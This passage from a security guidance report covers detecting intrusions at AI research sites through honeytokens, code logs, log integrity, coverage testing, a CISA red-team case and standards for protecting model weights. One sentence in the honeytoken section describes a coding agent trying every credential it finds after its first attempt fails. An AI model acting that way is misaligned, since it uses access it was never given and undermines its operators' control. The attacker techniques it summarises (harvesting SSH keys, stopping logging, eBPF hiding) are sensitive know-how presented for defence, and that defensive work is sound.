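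The token's location showed where the intruder had got in. A research group can get the same benefit by planting a different key on each machine and recording where each one is. The alert should include the time and source address, which investigators can match with the login and flow records. Grafana Labs advises keeping a triggered token as evidence and planting a new one straight away. The company reports no changes to its code and no access to customer data, so it seems to have caught the intrusion early. However, this one successful case doesn't show how often intruders ignore such keys.

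The main limitation of honeytokens is that careful intruders may not trigger them, so an untriggered honeytoken is weak evidence that nobody has broken in. Someone who wants a particular checkpoint may copy it without trying any keys, and an employee may already know which credentials are real. The intruder in the September marimo case looked at a different kind of planted trap twice without triggering it. Some tools, including TruffleHog according to Grafana Labs, can also recognise and skip certain free tokens, so defenders should test their tokens against common scanners.

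False alarms usually come from automated searches. If a planted file raises an alert whenever it is opened, backup programs, search indexers and researchers who scan a whole shared directory for text will trigger it. A planted key that raises an alert only when someone tries to use it produces far fewer false alarms, because reading or copying it has no effect. A company's own secret scanner can still trigger the alert, as can a coding agent that tries every credential it finds after its first attempt fails. Defenders can exempt the scanner's known account and address, but they shouldn't exempt coding agents, because an agent that tries unfamiliar credentials needs attention even if nobody has broken in.

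Groups should keep honeytokens out of datasets they plan to share. If a planted key ends up in a public dataset, strangers may try it for years, and each alert would show only that the dataset is public.

### Staff privacy and secrets in the logs

Logs of executed code and keystrokes can reveal a lot about the people who use a machine. NERSC's records showed that some users routed their web browsing through its systems, and Campbell suggests they may have done so to visit social networks that their own institutions blocked. Staff may reasonably fear that managers will use such a log to judge their work, since NERSC also found its log useful for purposes unrelated to security, such as solving users' technical problems.

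NERSC let each of its major groups help design and review the code, and announced the change to users in meetings and by email. It also tells users that it records most of their keystrokes and everything its systems display to them. This includes sessions they open from NERSC to other institutions, so it recommends against using its machines to connect elsewhere. Campbell reports that NERSC had no explicit legal obstacle to this monitoring. Employers elsewhere may have one, and should get legal advice and consult staff before they record code.

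Openness doesn't limit what staff can read in the log, so a group also needs rules about how they use it. Analysts can do most daily work with usernames, times, file paths and addresses. The group can keep the text of cells and prompts in a separate store that an analyst opens only for a named investigation and with a second person's approval. The store should log every search, because the people who run it could otherwise misuse it unnoticed.

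A more immediate danger is that researchers type passwords and tokens into cells, so an intruder who obtained the code log would have them all in one place. NERSC tries to filter passwords from its recordings but tells users that it can't guarantee catching them all. Its SSH software can also record passwords during login, which might help a criminal investigation. Campbell made this a build-time option, so nobody can switch it on later by changing a setting.

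Redacting every long string of random characters from the logs will remove most tokens, but also file hashes and model identifiers that an investigator needs. For known types of key, it is better to replace each key with a fingerprint calculated with a secret value. An analyst can then see that the same key appeared in two sessions without learning the key. Some secrets will still get through, so anyone who finds a working credential in a log should revoke it.

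Because of these risks, Databricks' *Audit log reference* strongly discourages customers from moving its logs elsewhere. The concern is reasonable because a group must protect every copy it makes, though Databricks also has a commercial interest in keeping data on its platform. A group could export only the usernames, times and identifiers it needs to join records, and leave the cell text on the platform.

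### Volume and retention

Code logs take up little space. In a made-up example, if 200 researchers each run 300 cells a day and each cell takes 2 kilobytes to log, including the username and other details, the logs grow by 120 MB a day, or about 44 GB a year. File events take up much more space. If each event takes 300 bytes, one job that opens a million images produces 300 MB of events every time it goes through the dataset.

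Dower advises against filtering events at the source, because nobody knows in advance which ones an investigation will need. Research machines can't always record every file event, though. A reasonable compromise is to log every notebook cell, every agent command and every time a key or checkpoint is opened, but only the total each job reads from dataset directories. If somebody steals a dataset, investigators would still know which job read it and how much that job read.

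How long to keep records depends on what they contain. Login, job and transfer records are small and less sensitive, and the theft at Google showed that investigators may need ones more than a year and a half old. The text of notebook cells becomes a greater privacy and security risk the longer a group keeps it. A group might keep cell text for 90 days and the other records for two years, and suspend deletion when an investigation begins. If it discovered an intrusion after six months, it could still trace the accounts and transfers but could no longer read the code.

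Microsoft's *Diagnostic log reference* says that Azure Databricks keeps audit logs for up to a year for security and fraud analysis. Because it may keep them for less time, customers who need the logs for a fixed period should arrange their own retention rather than rely on the provider's copy.

### When an intruder alters the logs

The cryptocurrency miners who hid behind ordinary users' accounts also stopped the machine's logging services and removed or altered login records, so the machine kept little evidence of how they had gained control. They had entered through a trusted outside organisation. The security company Group-IB identified the campaign in May 2026 and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, published its findings on July 30.

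The intruders had scheduled the miner to restart under several of the ordinary accounts. If an administrator had cleaned up only the administrator account, the miner would have returned, and the missing login records would have made the other affected accounts hard to find. Linux audit records might have helped if the audit system was running, because the login UID would have stayed the same when the intruders switched accounts. The scheduled jobs, however, would normally have had the login UID of whichever account ran them.

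Group-IB recommends sending logs immediately to an outside system that intruders can't alter. If a machine sends its logs once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to delete the only copy. The sending machine should be able to add entries but not change or delete old ones. The outside system should also have its own administrators and passwords, since an intruder who has taken over a GPU server may hold credentials for other research systems.

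Even then, the store protects only the entries it has already received. Intruders with administrator rights may stop new entries or send false ones, so investigators then need sources that the machine doesn't control, such as the firewall, the cloud provider and the power meter. Wake describes malware in more than 1,500 Arch Linux packages in June 2026. Where the malware gained administrator rights, it used eBPF to hide its activity from the system's own tools.

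The moment when logging stops is useful evidence. Group-IB advises raising an alert when somebody stops or changes a logging service, or when the administrator account switches rapidly into ordinary accounts. The second rule needs adjustment on research machines, where support staff and some job schedulers routinely switch accounts. As with missing GPU readings, the central store should also raise an alert when a machine stops sending entries, for example if a notebook server that normally sends 2,000 an hour sends none while the firewall still records its traffic.

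## How can an organisation test what it would miss?

A security team can test what it would miss by performing harmless actions on its own machines and checking whether each one is recorded, raises an alert and reaches someone who would respond. The team can usually look up how many machines have a sensor in its EDR console, but that number is a weaker measure because an installed sensor may send no events, leave out the user's name or lack a rule that raises an alert.

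### Installed sensors and tested coverage

Suppose an organisation has 400 research machines (all numbers in this example are invented). On each one, a tester opens a decoy SSH key, which should raise an alert that names the user. The table shows how many machines pass each stage, and each row after the first includes only machines from the row above.

| Stage | Machines | Share of 400 | Likely causes of the loss at this stage |
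|---|---:|---:|---|
| Has a sensor | 360 | 90% | Exempt, unsupported or forgotten machines |
| Sends events | 320 | 80% | Sensors that send only heartbeats |
| Ties events to a user | 240 | 60% | Shared container accounts, unset login UIDs |
| Produces an alert | 200 | 50% | File opens not collected, rule switched off |

The organisation would report 90 per cent coverage, but only 50 per cent of its machines passed the test. Of the 200 that failed, 40 have no sensor, so installing more sensors could fix at most a fifth of the failures. Missing names account for 80 failures, and sending the hub's record of who started each server to the central log store may fix many of them.

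The average can also hide where the failures are. If 180 of 250 workstations, 20 of 120 GPU machines and none of the 30 hub machines passed, the total would still be 200, but the machines with the checkpoints and the shared credentials would be the worst covered.

The total of 400 may be wrong. If network records show another 50 machines, none with a sensor, reported coverage falls to 80 per cent and tested coverage to 44 per cent.

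An organisation that can't test every machine can test a sample of each type, but a small sample can pass even when many other machines would fail. If 14 per cent of a large group would fail, a sample of 20 would include no failing machines about one time in 20.

Tested coverage applies to one action, but an intruder may perform many, on machines that pass the test as well as machines that fail it. Coverage of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the organisation would catch half of all intruders.

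### A programme of tests

The simplest check is to compare the EDR console's list of machines with lists that don't depend on the sensor. The network's record of assigned addresses shows which machines have connected recently, and the scheduler's configuration lists every compute machine. A computer that appears in either of these but not in the console has no sensor, or has one that never registered. The comparison can also reveal duplicates, because a reinstalled workstation may appear in the console twice and inflate the count. Rented cloud machines may be missing from both lists, so the team should also check the cloud provider's bill.

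A tester can check whether the sensors work by running a short script that starts a harmless program with a unique label in its command line, opens a decoy key and connects to a server the organisation owns. An analyst then searches the central log store for the label. If no event arrives, the fault is in the sensor or its connection. If events arrive without a user name, the link to the login records needs repair. If the events are complete but no alert follows, the fault is in the alert rule.

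The tester should run the script on every type of machine and through every route that researchers use, including SSH, a notebook cell, a browser terminal and a batch job. For clusters, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful checklist. It divides a system into zones for access, management, computing and data storage, and a test on the login machine doesn't cover the other three. Repeating the test during a heavy training job is also worthwhile, because buffers may fill up and lose events. If a busy sensor loses 40 per cent of events at random, a single test event has a 60 per cent chance of getting through, but the chance of ten all getting through is less than 1 per cent.

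After each kernel update, the team should run the same script on one machine of each type and compare the result with the one from before the update. The sensor may have stopped reporting file events while still reporting others, so checking only that some events arrive isn't enough. The team should make the same comparison after updating the sensor, introducing a new container image or changing the sandbox.

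A rule that flagged every download would pass a detection test but wouldn't be usable. The tester should therefore also set up an ordinary project, with its packages, datasets and tunnels, and count the alerts.

Scripts test single actions, but an exercise can test whether people connect several of them. In a joint exercise, often called a purple-team exercise, the testers perform a planned series of actions and tell the defenders about each one. The defenders look for the action in their records, fix whatever failed and ask the testers to repeat it. This finds broken detection rules and missing logs quickly, but it can't show whether the defenders would have noticed the actions without being told.

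An unannounced exercise can show what an organisation would miss. CISA runs such exercises in a format called SILENTSHIELD, which it used on a federal agency in early 2023. According to CISA, the testers first simulate a long intrusion without notice to measure how long an intruder could stay, then work directly with the organisation's staff. A research group could do the same on a small scale, with one unannounced day followed by a joint session. A few managers need to know in advance so that nobody shuts down a cluster in response to the test.

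### Checking Jupyter settings

An organisation can find some weaknesses in its configuration files before anyone exploits them. Jupyter's relevant settings may be spread over a dozen files and commands, so checking them by hand is slow. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* introduces jupysec, a tool that checks a Jupyter installation against almost 100 rules. NVIDIA's red team wrote the tool after frequently coming across Jupyter in its tests.

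The rules in jupysec check whether notebook servers require a token, which settings someone has changed from their defaults, and whether any programs start automatically with a notebook, according to *JupyterLab Security Utilities*, the tool's page on the Python package index. For each finding, jupysec gives the file, the line, the reason for concern and a suggested fix. It doesn't apply the fix, because that would probably break something in the researcher's setup. The page describes the tool as a pre-alpha release, so a group should try it on a test hub first.

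Jupysec finds risky settings and a few possible signs of compromise, but it can't establish that an intrusion has happened. NVIDIA gives the example of a script in a startup folder, which a researcher might use to connect to remote storage or an intruder might use to send data out. Jupysec would report both in the same way. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and runs ordinary cells may not change any settings.

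The tool also keeps no history. If a group saves each report outside the notebook server and compares it with the last one, it will notice a new startup script or a missing token requirement. File events may then show which account made the change.

### CISA's test of a critical infrastructure organisation

Few public accounts exist of full exercises at research sites, but CISA has published several from other organisations. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A, November 2024) describes an assessment, lasting about three months, that a US critical infrastructure organisation requested. In the first phase, testers with no inside knowledge of the network tried to get in, avoid detection and reach sensitive business systems. In the second, they performed 13 actions meant to provoke a response.

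The testers' phishing emails failed because an EDR product blocked the attached programs. The product also raised an alert, but nobody read it. The testers then found a web shell, a program that lets outsiders run commands on a web server, on a Linux machine. It had probably been left there during earlier security testing. From that server they reached an NFS share that had no_root_squash enabled, the same option that some Defender scans need. The share held the home directories of hundreds of Linux users, and the testers initially collected 61 SSH private keys from it. They obtained keys for two accounts with administrator rights on hundreds of servers.

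The defenders found much of the activity on Linux, but only after CISA officially told the organisation about the flaw the testers had used. Over several weeks they cut the testers' access to four machines. Flow records helped them trace how the testers had moved. They also noticed that someone was using an administrator's SSH key to log in to several machines at unusual times and for unusual durations. The organisation had no central identity system for Linux, so the defenders had to search every machine by hand for traces of the SSH logins, which slowed the work. Eventually they agreed to watch the testers without blocking them so that the assessment could continue.

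They noticed much less on Windows, where the testers took over a domain controller, a server that manages logins for the whole network. The second phase produced mixed results, of which these are examples:

| Testers' action | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sent 1 GB of mock sensitive data to an outside machine | A proxy probably blocked the first attempt, but a second in 100 MB blocks succeeded. Hours later, staff blocked the destination and removed access to the machine |
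| Created accounts with domain administrator rights | No alert, because the rule was switched off. Staff switched it on, and a repeat raised the alert |
| Put a well-known malicious file on a domain controller | Endpoint protection removed it |
| Made an unencrypted connection from a domain controller to an outside machine | CISA identified no reaction |
| Simulated ransomware on workstations | Two of nine users reported it |

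CISA couldn't see all of the organisation's responses, so it may have missed some. The disabled rule is still a good reason to repeat tests. An inventory might have listed the rule as present, but it took one harmless action to find the fault and another to confirm the repair. The data transfer shows why an organisation needs to track the cumulative total as well as limit single transfers.

CISA concluded that the organisation relied too heavily on EDR and had too little protection at the network level. EDR detected only a few of the testers' programs on Windows and Linux. One group of older machines had no EDR, and the testers stayed on them unnoticed for months. The organisation had also not properly set up intrusion detection for traffic between its public-facing and internal networks. CISA objected that staff depended on EDR alerts and traces of known attacks without also comparing network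 activity with what was normal. It did not object to EDR itself, and it counted the blocked phishing among the organisation's strengths.

Many of the Linux findings also apply to research sites, which often have shared home directories full of SSH keys and machines exempt from EDR. A group can test for the same weakness by putting a decoy key in a shared home directory, trying to use it from an exempt machine and checking whether anyone notices. The Windows findings matter less where researchers work almost entirely on Linux. Comparing a key's use with normal activity would also work better for a management server's key than for a researcher's.

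The defenders' success on Linux is weaker evidence than it looks, because they knew from CISA's warning where to start. In a 2022 assessment of a different large organisation, which CISA (2023) considered to have mature security, the defenders detected nothing, even when the testers tried to trigger a response. Two organisations that volunteered for testing can't provide a detection rate for others, and the 2024 advisory describes no notebook hubs or GPU clusters, so a research site would have to measure its own detection rate.

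### What standards and codes ask for

Some published requirements can be met with an installed sensor or a log, while others also require someone to test the defences.

The research organisation RAND has published the most detailed security recommendations for model weights. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND (2024) defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs at level 1 to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 1 includes a commercial endpoint product, such as antivirus software, and a log of which account accessed the weights and when. Level 2 adds a log that nobody can edit and a penetration test, in which an accredited outside firm tries to break in before the organisation considers the system secure.

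At level 3, RAND adds automated anomaly detection and a well-funded outside team that receives the system's code and an employee's credentials so it can also imitate an insider. RAND also asks for honeypots, although it notes that many experts consider them ineffective. Level 4 requires hardware that prevents changes to the monitoring logs, and software inside the protected environment that keeps trying to copy itself and reach the internet. That software mainly tests whether data can get out, so an organisation could pass the test without learning whether anyone would notice an attempt.

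RAND presents the levels as guidance for security teams, not as a standard, and its experts agreed much more about levels 1 and 2 than about the higher ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since turned level 5 into a standard, but its first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. RAND has since also defined levels for algorithmic insights, which are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's knowledge.

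The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety and security chapter dated July 10, 2025. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the code calls for model providers to detect suspicious activity with EDR or an intrusion detection system, and to have a team that monitors and responds to EDR alerts. It also calls for frequent red-teaming, regular independent reviews and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Allowing either EDR or intrusion detection is a weakness for research machines, which need records from both the host and the network. Providers don't have to follow the code. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that they may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against them since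 August 2, 2026.

NIST's guidance covers supercomputing centres more generally. The current version, by Guo and colleagues, dates from May 2026 and builds on NIST's "moderate" set of security controls. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the earlier draft, lists event logging, malware protection and system monitoring in its table of controls, with added advice on each for high-performance computing. The table also includes regular assessments of the controls and tests of incident response, but not penetration testing. The current version probably leaves out penetration testing too, because NIST reserves it for its "high" set.

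| Guidance | Sensor | Log | Proof that detection works |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 1 | Endpoint security product | Access to weights | No, only internal reviews |
| RAND, level 2 | Combined detection tools | All sensitive actions, not editable | Partly, through an outside penetration test |
| RAND, levels 3 and 4 | Anomaly detection and honeypots as well | Hardware protection at level 4 | Partly, through repeated red-teaming and attempts to get data out |
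| EU code, as summarised by ASIS | EDR or intrusion detection | No separate requirement listed | Partly, through red-teaming and outside reviews |
| NIST, as drafted by Guo and colleagues | Malware protection and monitoring | Yes | Partly, through assessments and incident response tests |

None of them specifies what share of test actions must raise an alert. A red team can also satisfy its contract by reporting how it reached the weights, without recording whether anyone noticed. An organisation can use the contract to require the team to log the time of every action, so that defenders can match each action to their first record, first alert and first response. It can also set its own rule, for example that every type of machine that can read a checkpoint must pass the harmless test monthly and after each kernel update.
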